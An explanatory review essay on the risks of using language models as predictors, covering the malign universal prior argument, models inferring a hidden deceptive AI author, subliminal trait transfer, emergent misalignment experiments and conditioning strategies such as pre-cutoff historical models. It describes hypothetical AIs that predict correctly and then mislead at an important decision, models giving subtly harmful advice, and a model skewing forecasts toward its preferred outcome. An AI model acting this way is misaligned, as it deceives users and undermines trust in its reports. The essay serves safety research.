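1. They discover that a short program describes their physics, and infer that what happens in their world contributes to the universal prior.
2. They look for other worlds in which someone uses the prior to make an important decision.
3. They arrange events in their own world so that a simple program reading from it would print the same data that the decision-maker has seen.
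4. Their program keeps its weight as long as the copied data is correct. When the important decision arrives, they change the output to suit their own goals.

Whether this works depends on the lengths of the competing programs. In a made-up example, describing our universe takes 300 bits and locating the right sensor takes another 120, for a total of 420. Describing the other universe and how to read data from it takes 250 bits, and specifying its inhabitants' choice of this particular sensor takes another 150, for a total of 400. Their program is 20 bits shorter, so it gets about a million times the weight. If it were 20 bits longer than ours instead, it would get about a millionth of the weight.

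Xu gives rough reasons to expect the inhabitants to have an advantage. A simple simulated universe that produces intelligent life might take 10 to 1,000 bytes to describe. Its inhabitants could also concentrate on the worlds where they have the most to gain. He guesses that one world in a million to a billion uses a version of the prior that favors them, and that one decision in 1,000 is important. Ignoring all other worlds and decisions would save about 30 to 40 bits. The conclusion depends on these guesses about quantities nobody can measure.

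### Objections to the universal-prior argument

Xu argues that a program that predicts correctly and then misleads need not be longer than one that just predicts correctly. Nobody has to write the change into the program, because it results from a plan the simulated inhabitants made themselves. Xu also thinks groups with different goals might not cancel one another out, because one simple universe could dominate a given decision, and rival groups could take turns by each interfering at random 1% of the time.

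Cohen's *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like* raises a more basic problem. The inhabitants can study their own world, but they can't observe which parts of it the program prints. In Cohen's example, a small machine has 80 instructions that affect its output, each with three equally likely settings. Nothing in the simulated world reveals which of the 3^80 combinations is right, so the inhabitants can only guess, however intelligent they are.

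Christiano replied that the people sending the data only have to make it easier to read than data from a randomly placed camera on Earth, which also takes a complicated program to pick out. They could send the same data through many channels, such as unusually energetic physical events, star-sized patterns of matter, or vast numbers of cameras. Cohen was not persuaded that trying hard helps people who have no information about the output. The disagreement is partly about which simple ways of reading data from a universe are most common, and neither had a calculation to settle it.

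Limited computing power may also make it hard for the inhabitants to manipulate the prior. They would have to predict its output, and the prior includes programs that take as much computation to run as their own world. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* objects that the argument depends on a gap between the computing power needed to use the prior and that needed to understand it well enough to control it. A commenter replied that such gaps are common, since some algorithms solve the same problem far more efficiently than others. The inhabitants would then need a more efficient algorithm than the predictor's.

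Another reply is that a predictor that takes simulations seriously may be reasoning well. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* describes this as its author's earlier view, which the author later became less confident of. On that view, if a good reasoner would expect the simulation's operators to interfere, people should expect it too, and there has been no attack. Either way, users still have a practical problem. They want a forecast for the world in which they will act on it, and a forecast of what the operators will show can be disastrous there.

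A predictor might also protect itself by ignoring the simulators. One commenter on the same post points out that simulators who want influence have no reason to simulate a predictor that will ignore them. This resembles refusing to pay blackmailers so that nobody bothers to blackmail you. Hubinger and colleagues doubt that training a system only to predict would produce such a policy, because the policy is closer to how an agent behaves.

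The argument may not depend on the universal prior. Matolcsi's *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* holds that this part can be replaced by a more general one. So language models, which don't run every possible program, could still be vulnerable if they assign enough probability to being in a simulation.

### One physical camera or any source that fits

According to Hubinger and colleagues, the danger depends on how a model represents its camera. One kind of model predicts the output of a specific physical process, such as its developers' actual collection of internet text. The model may be uncertain about the details, but it considers only real-world processes of this kind. A simulated copy of the internet is a different source, so what the simulation's operators would show doesn't affect the prediction.

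Another kind of model gives some probability to anything that could have produced its data, as the universal prior does. This includes both the real process that collected the data and a simulation of that process. Both may fit all the data so far but lead to different predictions about what comes next.

If a model assigns some probability to every possible source of its data, unlikely conditions make a simulation more probable, just as they do a hidden AI author. Suppose the model initially assigns a probability of 1 in 100,000 to its data coming from a simulation whose operators would show whatever the user conditions on. A condition with a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring naturally raises this to about 1%. The user can't rule out the simulation by adding another observation, because the operators could show that too.

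Training might produce the physical kind of model by default. Keeping track of possible simulations doesn't improve predictions of ordinary text, so a model might not devote capacity to it. However, if training produces a general method of searching for explanations, that search will include simulations whether or not they are useful. The two kinds of model could perform equally well in training, and Hubinger and colleagues think developers would probably have to inspect a model's internals to be confident which kind they had.

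A model with a fixed physical camera would still predict the text that other AI systems publish in the real world.

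## What experiments on language models show about predicting AI authors

No experiment has yet tested the whole sequence in which a model is asked for something people rarely achieve, infers that a misaligned AI wrote it, writes what that AI would write, and so misleads a reader into acting. Existing studies each address one step, some examining whether a model infers an AI author and others whether it reproduces another AI's traits. The effect on readers has the least evidence, because none of these studies gave the resulting text to people and recorded what they did.

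### The article by "an AI writer"

The earliest observation came from text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3.5. Hubinger and colleagues gave it only the heading "The future of AI" and used a setting that always picks the most likely next piece of text. It wrote a bland article about job losses and misuse. When they then added "This article was written by", the model continued with "an AI writer". When they asked for the author directly under the heading, before the article, it named "Sophia". They suggested that the model might have picked up signs of AI authorship in the article, or that it might have learned that such a line at the end of an article usually means an AI wrote it.

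This is only weak support for the first link, inferring an AI author, because it is a single sample and OpenAI had fine-tuned the model in a way that may have biased it toward describing itself as an AI. The researchers reproduced the sample on the same day but got different outputs later. They also tried some of their prompts about alignment research on davinci, which had not been fine-tuned, but at this setting it mostly repeated itself or recited memorized text.

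### How much AI text is on the web

How readily a model should suspect an AI author depends partly on how common AI authors are. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots of Common Crawl, a collection of web pages that developers use to train models. They estimate that in August 2026 about 24% of pages contained text that a language model had written or revised. The share was close to zero before 2022. It grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

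Programs that detect AI text make mistakes, so Visokay and colleagues used two of them and corrected for their errors. They checked for false alarms on pages from before 2022, which contain hardly any AI text, and used texts of known origin to measure how often each detector missed AI text. AI text was most common on the least connected sites, such as those of small businesses and local clubs, at 27.5% of pages, compared with 11.6% on the most connected sites, such as Wikimedia and the Internet Archive.

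If 24% of texts have an AI author, a feature about three times as common in AI text as in human text should lead a model to assign equal probability to AI and human authorship. If the share were 2%, the feature would have to be 49 times as common.

The share of web pages written by AI is only a rough guide to what a model learns, because developers filter their training text and some try to remove AI writing from it. The share also includes pages that a person wrote and a chatbot edited. Most importantly, it covers AI authors of every kind, most of them writing for ordinary businesses. It therefore makes an AI author more likely in general, but doesn't show how often that author would be misaligned.

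### Recognizing AI writing

These numbers can influence a prediction only if the model can tell AI text from human text. The two detectors that Visokay and colleagues used suggest that the text contains enough information to do this. Open Pangram is a language model with only 3 billion parameters that its developers fine-tuned for the task. Binoculars needs no special training and uses how predictable a text is to existing language models. It performed much worse outside English, where it detected only about 15% of the AI texts in one test.

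Knowing who wrote a text helps predict its next word, so pretraining might well teach a model to recognize the signs of authorship that a detector uses. But a working detector doesn't show that an ordinary model uses this information when it continues a prompt.

Researchers have more often tested whether models recognize their own writing, with mixed results. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews several of these tests. Panickssery and colleagues found that models could to some extent distinguish their own outputs from those of people and other models, and became very good at it after fine-tuning. Davidson and colleagues used different prompts and found no consistent ability, because the models chose the answer that seemed best. *Know Thyself?* (2025), whose full title refers to the "incapability" of AI self-recognition, tested ten models on samples from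 the same ten. Each model had to decide whether it had written a sample and, in a harder task, which of the ten had.

Asking a model who wrote something tests what it reports, while a prediction could depend on authorship without any report. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, therefore measured the entropy of a model's predictions, which is low when the model is confident about the next word:

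H = −Σ p(v) log p(v), summing over every possible next word or word fragment v

In one experiment, five chat models answered the same 20 prompts, and each model then read all the answers. Every model was more confident when reading its own answers than when reading any other model's. The effect was essentially absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion.

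Training beyond pretraining seems to produce this effect. The gap disappeared when Asvin G. and Lindsey gave the same texts to the base version of Llama-3.1-70B, which had only been pretrained. In a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model, the gap first appeared after fine-tuning on example conversations, and only for text in the assistant's part of the conversation. Later training stages extended it to text elsewhere. *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025) describes a similar contrast in an earlier study by Ackerman and colleagues, where a Llama chat model recognized its own text across several tasks and its base model did poorly.

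The base model's result doesn't clearly count against the first link, even though a base model is the kind of pure predictor Hubinger and colleagues have in mind, because all five authors in the comparison were AI systems. A base model could respond to them in the same way because it treats all their writing as AI text, or because authorship doesn't affect its predictions at all. A test of the first link would compare human and AI text of similar content and check whether a base model's continuation changes with the apparent author.

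Self-recognition also matters because users commonly feed a model's output back in as part of the next prompt. Hubinger and colleagues warned that a model that recognized this text as its own might predict itself, and whatever it said next would then be a correct prediction. They thought recognition might be easier than imitation, because some things are easier to check than to produce. For example, it is easy to multiply two numbers to check whether they are the factors of a very large number, but finding the factors can be practically impossible. A model could therefore recognize a document as a model's work if it contained wrong factors where a real-world document would have correct ones.

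### Forecasts and present-day text with a later date

A prompt dated 2030 exposes its user to the AI systems of 2030 only if the model treats it as a request for a forecast. The model might instead write what someone today would write under that date, such as a story. Hubinger and colleagues thought GPT-3.5 mostly did this. Even when they explicitly asked for a text from the future, GPT-3.5 tended to use "today" to mean the present.

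Hubinger and colleagues also tried an informal test in which text-davinci-002 judged whether excerpts from newspaper articles were authentic. It often rejected an article dated after 2022 that it had accepted with an earlier date, even if nothing in the article pointed to a particular year. But the pattern was irregular, and the model might reject an article dated 2050 but accept the same one dated 2100. It also accepted a report of snow in New York in July and one of success in the midterm elections in a year without any. Its judgments may therefore have had little to do with whether it considered the future fictional, and Hubinger and colleagues held that view only weakly. They had earlier published an example in which adding a future date seemed to improve an answer, but removed it when further tests left them unsure that the effect was real.

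Like the "AI writer" sample, this output came from a fine-tuned model, and results from models far weaker than today's can't establish how current models treat dates. Good scores on forecasting questions wouldn't establish this either, because a model might give a sensible probability for an election result and still continue a page dated 2030 as if it were fiction written today.

Pretraining doesn't rule out real forecasts. A model trained on text up to 2021 may later receive text from 2022, so it could plausibly predict text written after its training data. Hubinger and colleagues suggested that developers could encourage this by presenting documents in date order or by labelling each one with its date and web address. Without such training, a model that writes present-day text under a later date won't predict future AI systems, but it can still predict current ones, which already contribute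 to about a quarter of web pages.

### Traits that pass from one model to another

An AI's text can also pass the AI's traits to another model without that model inferring anything about the author. Cloud and colleagues demonstrated this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the experiment.

1. The experimenters tell one model, the teacher, that it is obsessed with cats.
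2. The teacher continues lists of numbers, such as 845, 778, 982.
3. The experimenters fine-tune another model, the student, on these lists, which never mention cats.
4. They ask the student for its favorite animal, and it sometimes answers with enthusiasm for cats.

The effect appeared reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and in the smaller Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It isn't limited to numbers. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports it in all eight new tasks tested with the Qwen model, even after two filters had removed references to the trait. Its strength varied widely. In a summarization task, a preference for whales passed to the student close to 100% of the time, but a preference for giraffes did not pass at all.

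Researchers agree less about the cause. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) explains it through steering vectors, which are directions in a model's internal activity that bring out a trait when added to that activity. Traits that the experimenters could not bring out this way did not pass to the student.

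The results also conflict on whether the teacher and student models must be alike. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* tested three animals and found no transfer between OLMo and Qwen chat models. A Qwen student trained on numbers from a cat-loving OLMo teacher named cats in 1.2% of its answers, down from 2.0% before training. For tigers, the rate fell from 8.4% to 2.6%. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found that transfer between base models did not require the same starting weights, training text, size or architecture. Base models are closer to the predictors this concern is about. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) cites evidence that ordinary language can carry a trait between architectures, and that Cloud and colleagues' attempts between different models may mostly have failed because they used numbers.

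*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) calls the transfer of traits between models brittle, and its tests only cover teachers and students that began as the same model. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* describes an experiment that repeated the transfer over several rounds, starting from the base model each time. The seven traits tested usually weakened or stayed the same. In the rare runs where a trait grew stronger, the model's writing got worse.

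More serious traits can also pass between models through text. Fine-tuning a model on narrow data, such as insecure code, can make it misaligned in unrelated situations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) collected self-descriptions from a copy of GPT-4.1 that had become misaligned in this way. Training the original GPT-4.1 on these descriptions made it misaligned too, at a slightly higher rate than the copy. The increase was in its actions as an agent more than in what it said. Self-descriptions from the original model had no similar effect.

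These experiments support the second link, reproducing another AI's traits, but through training rather than prompting. A predictive model given a suspicious prompt would write as a misaligned AI for that prompt only, and its weights would not change. In subliminal learning, training on the other AI's text changes the student's weights, and the trait then appears in unrelated conversations. A liking for whales is also much simpler to reproduce than a plan to deceive a reader. The experiments matter most for people who would use predictions as training data, since those predictions could pass on traits that no human reader would notice in the text.

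### How the training text portrays AI

A model also learns what to expect of AI systems from what people write about them. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 500 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of web text, then on 50 billion more tokens in a second stage. One model received ordinary text, and another received text with most discussion of AI filtered out. Two more received ordinary text with about 1% invented documents added, in which AI systems in high-stakes situations behaved badly for one model and well for the other.

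They then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it two possible actions in situations involving deception, shutdown or power. One set of questions was drawn from articles and similar sources, and another from textbooks. The invented documents covered situations like those in the first set but not those in the second. The figures show how often each model chose the misaligned action.

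| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Added documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Added documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The documents about well-behaved AI had by far the largest effect, and that effect extended to questions the documents did not cover. The evidence that bad examples cause harm is weaker, because the rise from 45% to 51% only brings the result closer to the 50% expected from guessing, and the textbook questions showed no rise.

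Tice and colleagues next gave all four models the same further training in following instructions and avoiding harm. When they also told the models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the one trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action in 34% of the article questions, and the one trained on good examples did so in 9%. Surprisingly, the model trained on text about misaligned AI now did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make it easier for later training to remove. They had the budget for only one training run per model, and their models were too small for realistic tests of deception.

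This experiment is the best controlled evidence for the second link. It shows that a model can reproduce behavior from descriptions of AI, even if no AI has behaved that way. This fits Hubinger and colleagues' claim that a model could predict a superintelligent misaligned AI before one exists. But the prompt told the models that they were AI assistants, so the experiment didn't test whether a model would infer an AI author from a difficult request.

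Stories about people can have a similar effect. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories in which one person helps another. In 100 of them, the helper responds to an insult by giving subtly harmful advice in a friendly tone. The experimenters had another language model play a user asking for advice about topics such as medicine, money and home safety. The fine-tuned model gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations when this user became rude, and in none when the user stayed polite. Without the 100 stories, the rate with a rude user was 0.9%.

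The assistant copied some characters more than others. In another experiment, helpful characters began talking about bees when someone told them not to do something, and dismissive characters began talking about crows. After training on both, the assistant was more likely to talk about bees than crows. If the experimenters instructed it to be dismissive, the dismissive characters had more influence. A model may therefore take on behavior from any author, human or AI, who resembles the character it is playing.

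The harmful advice is also the result closest to the third link, affecting the reader, because it resembles what a manipulative author would write. In one example, the assistant first gives sensible advice about a kitchen circuit breaker that keeps tripping, then tells a rude user to bypass it. But the user was a language model, another model judged whether the advice was harmful, and nobody tested whether a person would have followed it.

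### Whether an assistant is still a predicted character

Most people now use language models that developers have trained to do more than predict text. The argument about AI authors applies to these assistants only to the extent that they still work as predictors. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that they largely do. On their account, pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant, so users are talking to something like a character in a story. If this is right, every conversation asks a predictive model to predict an AI system, which Hubinger and colleagues consider highly unsafe because the predicted AI may itself be unsafe.

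Emergent misalignment, in which a model trained to write insecure code becomes broadly misaligned, is part of the case for this view. A person who slips insecure code into someone's program is probably malicious in other ways, so a model trained on such code predicts a more malicious assistant. If the user in the training examples asks for insecure code, writing it is no longer a sign of malice, and the broad misalignment does not appear. Marks and colleagues also started a sentence in Claude Opus 4's private reasoning about a secret goal it should hide, and the model completed it with making paperclips. They find it extremely implausible that anything in the assistant's later training would have encouraged this goal, which is familiar from writing about AI takeover.

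*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) located directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to four character traits. Directions found early in pretraining still brought out the same traits in the finished chat model, which suggests that later training adjusted an existing character. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) warns that if an assistant combines fragments of many people's characters, it may inherit values that nobody chose. Marks and colleagues note that text about earlier chatbots also seems to shape the characters that current ones play, so the fragments come from machines as well as people.

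*Story Imprinting* may conflict with this account, because its assistant took on traits from stories that contained no AI. Asvin G. and Lindsey raise a more general objection. In pretraining, a model predicts text that it cannot influence. Later training usually applies only to the assistant's words and often rewards them for how well they work, not for how likely they are. Asvin G. and Lindsey argue that the model may then stop simulating the assistant and start acting as it. Their results on self-recognition are consistent with this, as is their finding that chat models, unlike base models, settle on a topic before writing the first word of an answer to an open question.

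Marks and colleagues leave open whether the model is like an operating system that runs the assistant and has no goals of its own, or an alien agent that plays the assistant for its own reasons. It might also fall between these, with a simple mechanism that switches between characters to achieve something none of them wants, such as keeping users engaged. In its *persona selection model*, a shorter statement of the idea, Anthropic is confident that character prediction is an important part of how assistants behave, but less sure that it explains everything.

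Fine-tuning can shift a language model's predictions toward outcomes the assistant would prefer. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user promises to toss a coin and, depending on the result, ask for either a simple probability calculation or help poisoning a city's water. The message broke off just before the result, and the model had to continue the user's words. It wrote "heads", which led to the harmless task, 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The same preference appeared across 50 versions of the test, while the base model usually gave each side about an even chance. A user who asks such a system for a forecast therefore cannot assume that the answer reflects only how likely each outcome is.

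## Choosing a predicted world with fewer dangerous AI systems

If fine-tuning has pushed a model toward outcomes its assistant prefers, choosing a better condition will not make it a pure predictor again. For a model that does predict its data, Hubinger and colleagues consider several ways to choose a world in which people, rather than misaligned AI systems, write the predicted text. Each also adds risk because, by Bayes' rule, an unlikely condition makes it more probable that an AI secretly wrote the text. A condition therefore helps only if it removes more risk than it adds.

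### Predictions of the near future

The simplest choice is to predict only a short way ahead, which leaves less time for someone to build a misaligned AI. Suppose the baseline probability is 0.1%, as in the earlier examples, and the chance of a new misaligned AI is 2% a year. The predicted world then has about a 0.27% chance of containing such an AI after one month and about an 18% chance after ten years.

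The 0.27% applies to requests for ordinary work, such as next month's research papers, which people will almost certainly write. If the user instead asks for a breakthrough that people would make within a month in only 1 world out of 10,000, and the AI would fake whatever the user asks for, the chance of an AI author rises to 96%. If people had a 10% chance of making the same breakthrough within ten years, the chance of an AI author with a ten-year horizon would be 69%. A short horizon therefore suits modest requests but makes ambitious ones more dangerous.

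Users could try to make up for the lost time by dividing a problem into parts and running many short predictions in parallel. Hubinger and colleagues point out that the risk accumulates across runs. If each run independently has a probability p of containing text written by a deceptive AI, users should expect to encounter such text after about 1/p runs. At 0.27% per run, that is about 370 runs, and the chance of encountering it at least once in 100 runs is 24%.

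However, the runs may not be independent. If the model is nearly certain whether deceptive AI is likely, even though the users are unsure, then either almost all the runs come from people or almost all come from an AI, and extra runs add little risk. Parallel runs can't replace research in which each step depends on the last, because feeding one run's result into the next makes the condition less likely.

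### Disasters, wars and chip shortages

A user can look further ahead by conditioning on an event that holds back AI development. Hubinger and colleagues list a natural disaster that destroys chip factories, a breakdown in international supply chains, a steep rise in the price of computing, a catastrophic solar flare and a collapse of interest in AI. Their most extreme example is a nuclear war that sets civilization back but leaves enough safety researchers alive to keep working for a long time. The event only has to be reasonably likely according to the model and delay AI substantially, so it need not be desirable.

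These events can make a new AI less likely, but they can't remove one that already exists in secret. Suppose a disaster has a probability of 0.01, and people would produce the desired research result with a probability of 0.01 after it. Together they have a probability of

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

This is below the baseline probability of 0.001. If a hidden AI would fake both the disaster and the result, the chance of an AI author changes as follows.

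| What the user conditions on | Probability without a hidden AI | Chance of a hidden AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0.1% |
| The disaster | 0.01 | 9% |
| The disaster and the research result | 0.0001 | 91% |

Conditioning on the disaster alone might still be worthwhile. If it removed a 20% risk of someone building a new misaligned AI during the predicted period, the total risk would fall from about 20% to 9%. The user could then read the research people ordinarily produce after such a disaster. Also conditioning on a result they would rarely produce brings back the original problem.

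The 91% also depends on the AI faking the disaster. If the AI would neither cause a solar flare nor fake reports of one, the flare is no evidence for or against a hidden AI. The research result is then the only evidence against human authorship, and the chance of a hidden AI is 9% instead of 91%. An event outside anyone's control may therefore be a better condition than a political decision, which an AI could bring about by persuading people. This advantage disappears if the AI controls the records that the model treats as its camera.

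A disaster can also make the research less likely. People recovering from a nuclear war would have fewer laboratories and less money, and a chip shortage would deprive safety researchers of the systems they need to study. A mild shortage would do less damage to research but would also delay AI less.

The user's own estimates may also be badly wrong. If the user thinks the disaster has a 1% chance but the model gives it only 1 in 10,000, conditioning on the disaster alone raises the chance of a hidden AI to 91%. For future events, users could check their estimates by generating continuations without any condition and having a program count how often the event appears. An event with a 1 in 10,000 chance would appear about ten times in 100,000 continuations. This method is much less useful for measuring the baseline probability of a hidden AI, because text from a competent hidden AI would look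 like everyone else's.

### Worlds where people build AI by a safer method

A user can try to make the AI systems in the predicted world trustworthy instead of excluding advanced AI. Hubinger and colleagues suggest conditioning on a world where all the major developers use a method that seems safer. One candidate is imitative amplification, which trains a model to imitate a person who can consult copies of the model. Another is whole brain emulation, which runs a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer. If the model then predicts that an AI produced an impressive result, that AI is more likely to be well-intentioned.

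The user still has to know which method to ask for, and anyone who knew of a reliable one could use it in the real world. A prediction helps only if it can supply something the real world lacks, such as better coordination between developers. The user might also condition the prediction on news reports that a method has worked, even if they can't describe the method in detail.

Whether such reports help depends on how likely the model already considers the method to work. Suppose developers would announce success in half the worlds where the method works and, by mistake, in a tenth of the worlds where it fails. If the model gives the method a 30% chance of working, the announcement raises this to 68%. If it starts at 1%, the announcement raises it only to about 5%, and in most of the worlds that fit the condition the announcement is mistaken. If the model gives the method no chance of working,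 the announcement must result from error or manipulation in every world that fits the condition.

Hubinger and colleagues think this proposal can't be the main safeguard until people understand much better how to align powerful AI. They think it is more useful as a backstop. A user who tries to exclude AI from the predicted world can add the condition that anyone who does build AI will use the safer method. This might also help when the model predicts another predictor, which predicts another, in a chain that ends with an AI agent. It would not stop honest predictors from creating self-fulfilling prophecies.

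### Asking the model which condition to use

Users could ask the model for advice on conditioning before they ask for anything more ambitious. Hubinger and colleagues consider this a better starting point than a full alignment solution because people are more likely to make progress on the narrower question. Suppose people have a 10% chance of writing good advice on conditioning and a 0.1% chance of solving alignment. If there is also a 0.1% baseline chance of an AI that would fake either document, the chance that an AI wrote it is about 1% for the advice and 50% for the solution.

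Users still need a reason to trust the advice, and acting on bad advice could be worse than reading one bad answer. A misaligned AI could recommend a condition that looks cautious but makes its own text more likely to appear in every later prediction. Users would therefore have to find, without the model's help, a reasonably safe way to ask the first question.

Even in an honest answer, the predicted researchers may conclude that there is no safe way to get powerful work from a predictive model. Careful developers who had spent years building such a model in the hope of a better answer could by then have lost their lead over less careful ones. Hubinger and colleagues therefore want people to work on the question now. Any progress would also raise the probability the model assigns to human researchers eventually succeeding.

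### Predicting the past

Conditioning on future events can't reduce the risk below the probability that a misaligned AI able to fake the observations exists today. Hubinger and colleagues instead suggest training a model only on text from before capable AI, then asking it about the years between the end of that text and the present. The baseline is then the probability that such an AI existed at the earlier date. If the model assigns this a probability of one in a billion, a user could ask for something with a one in a million chance and face only about a 0.1% chance that such an AI wrote the predicted text, provided no such AI could arise during the predicted period.

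The user can also invent events after the cutoff, the date when the training text ends. A model with a 2015 cutoff has no data that contradicts a worldwide chip shortage in 2016, so it can treat reports of one as ordinary news and predict what researchers would have done in the following years.

Predicting the past also makes self-fulfilling prophecies less of a problem, since an answer given today can't affect what happened in 2016. But the model has to infer that it is running after the period it predicts, or it may still account for its own influence. Even if it does infer this, it could treat its answer as evidence of what similar models output during that period.

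The model's own existence is also evidence about the years after its cutoff, since its size and design might reveal that people went on to build advanced AI. Hubinger and colleagues worry that a model that uses this evidence could predict its own creation in every history, whatever the user had conditioned on. It might even place its creation too early, so that the predicted world contains the predictor the user was trying to avoid.

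A current model would be more capable, and developers would not have to discard recent text. But its training data would contradict the different past it was asked about. In Hubinger and colleagues' example, a user conditions on a nuclear war in 2020, but the model has text up to 2022 that shows no such war. The model might work out what would have followed, or it might instead treat the prompt as fiction or infer that a deceptive AI has manipulated the record.

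If a current model could handle such requests, the user would have far more freedom. In *Conditioning Generative Models*, for example, Jermyn imagines 2,000 years of alignment research that begin with a ban on machine-learning research in the year 2000. Chips with more than 10,000 transistors become controlled substances, humanity spends 2% of its income on alignment, and researchers eventually publish a textbook with the solution. Jermyn suggests generating several versions of the textbook from slightly different histories and comparing them. This could expose random mistakes, but agreement would prove little if the same kind of AI had written every version.

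Developers could also remove the contradicting text before training, so that the data describes the world they want. Hubinger and colleagues warn that the model might then learn to predict the developers' filter. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) studies holding a current model to an earlier cutoff through prompting, which requires no retraining. A prompt leaves the later information in the model's weights, so it gives a much weaker guarantee than training without that information.

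### Models trained only on older text

Researchers have recently built several models of the kind needed to predict the past, though for other reasons. Economists want to test forecasts with models that have not read about the outcome, and historians want models that write from the viewpoint of an earlier period.

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a model trained on English text from before 1931. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) presents TypewriterLM, whose training text ends in 1913. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) adds models trained on Polish text from before 1918 and describes Ranke-4B, an earlier family of historical models. *DatedGPT* (2026) and *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (Kelly, Schwab and colleagues, 2026) cover more recent years, each with a series of models that have cutoffs at the end of successive years.

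| Model | Parameters | Training text | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens | 1913 |
| Ranke-4B | 4 billion | 80 billion tokens | Several, 1913 to 1946 |
| talkie | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens | End of 1930 |
| DatedGPT | 1.3 billion | About 100 billion tokens per model | Yearly, 2013 to 2024 |
| Kelly and colleagues' largest | 4 billion | Up to 1 trillion tokens | Yearly, 2013 to 2024 |

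These cutoffs protect the user only if later text doesn't leak into the collection. An old book may contain a modern introduction, or a library may have recorded the wrong date. Levine and colleagues filtered their collection with a program that looks for anachronisms, but an early version of talkie could still describe Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and his legislation. The 13-billion-parameter version also has some information about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

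Luo and colleagues tested for leakage with 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. They first measured the probability each model assigned to a description of an event together with its date. The historical models assigned lower probabilities to events after their cutoffs, while a modern model showed no such drop. The researchers then asked the models to explain 1,744 of the events and say when they happened. TypewriterLM gave a correct date and explanation for 0.1% of the events after its cutoff, and talkie for none. When only the explanation had to be correct, the figures rose to 0.6% and 0.9%.

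If a model also does badly on events from before its cutoff, its low scores on later events are only weak evidence that its training data is clean. The same version of TypewriterLM correctly dated and explained only 6.2% of the events from before its cutoff, compared with 34.5% for talkie. Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to long-running publications that the library had dated by their first volume. A more capable model might use many such pieces of later text that these tests miss.

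For predicting the past, leaks about computers and AI matter most, because they could lead the model to assign some probability to an AI author. Training a model to follow instructions can introduce AI writing directly. Levine and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge talkie's answers, then trained talkie on conversations between it and Claude Opus 4.6. They acknowledge that this shapes its behavior, and report that an earlier version responded in lists after such training. Since traits can pass between models through training text, this step could undo some of the cutoff's protection.

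Other developers also try to keep later influences out of this stage. TypewriterLM's training answers use only words from historical source passages, apart from a short list of function words, although modern models helped write and select some of the examples. DatedGPT draws each model's instruction examples from documents in that year's training text. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) uses a screening prompt to check whether someone could have written an entire conversation with only the information available before 2000. A user worried about AI authors could also skip this training and use the base model, though it would be harder to instruct.

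The historical models are still weak. Luo and colleagues tested them on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. Random guessing would score 25%. TypewriterLM scored 36% and talkie scored 50%. GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model from 2019, scored 49%, and Qwen3-4B, a modern model with 4 billion parameters, scored 66%. Some of the difference comes from the test's modern language. When Luo and colleagues rewrote a subset of suitable questions in older prose, TypewriterLM's score rose to 40% and Qwen3-4B's fell to 54%.

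Levine and colleagues also gave talkie a few examples of computer programs and asked it to write new ones. Its correct answers were all one-line programs or small changes to the examples. Part of the difficulty is the quality of the text, which has to be transcribed from scans of old books. In controlled experiments, models trained on conventional machine transcriptions learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70%.

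Long forecasts are harder still. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* (2026) reports that talkie described a 2026 in which steamships cross between London and New York in ten days. It also described a second world war as unlikely, though Futurism's *New AI Trained Only on Pre-1930 Data* (2026) mentions a user who got a prediction of one in 1936. These are single answers, and talkie may have been writing what someone in 1930 would have imagined, not making its best forecast. If so, a user asking for decades of later research would get 1930s speculation about that research.

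So far, talkie has shown no sign of the problem posed by a model's own existence. According to Futurism, Duvenaud said talkie can't yet work out its own cutoff date. A more capable model with a later cutoff would have more evidence to work from, since its training text would discuss language models.

A cutoff of 1930 makes an AI author extremely unlikely, but it also leaves out digital computers and everything people have written about AI safety. A cutoff between about 2015 and 2021 would be more useful for alignment research because it would include modern machine learning, and Visokay and colleagues found almost no AI-written web pages from before 2022. But the user would have to limit predictions to dates before capable AI systems became common, because a model with a 2021 cutoff that predicts research from 2026 is predicting a period when such systems write much of the web.

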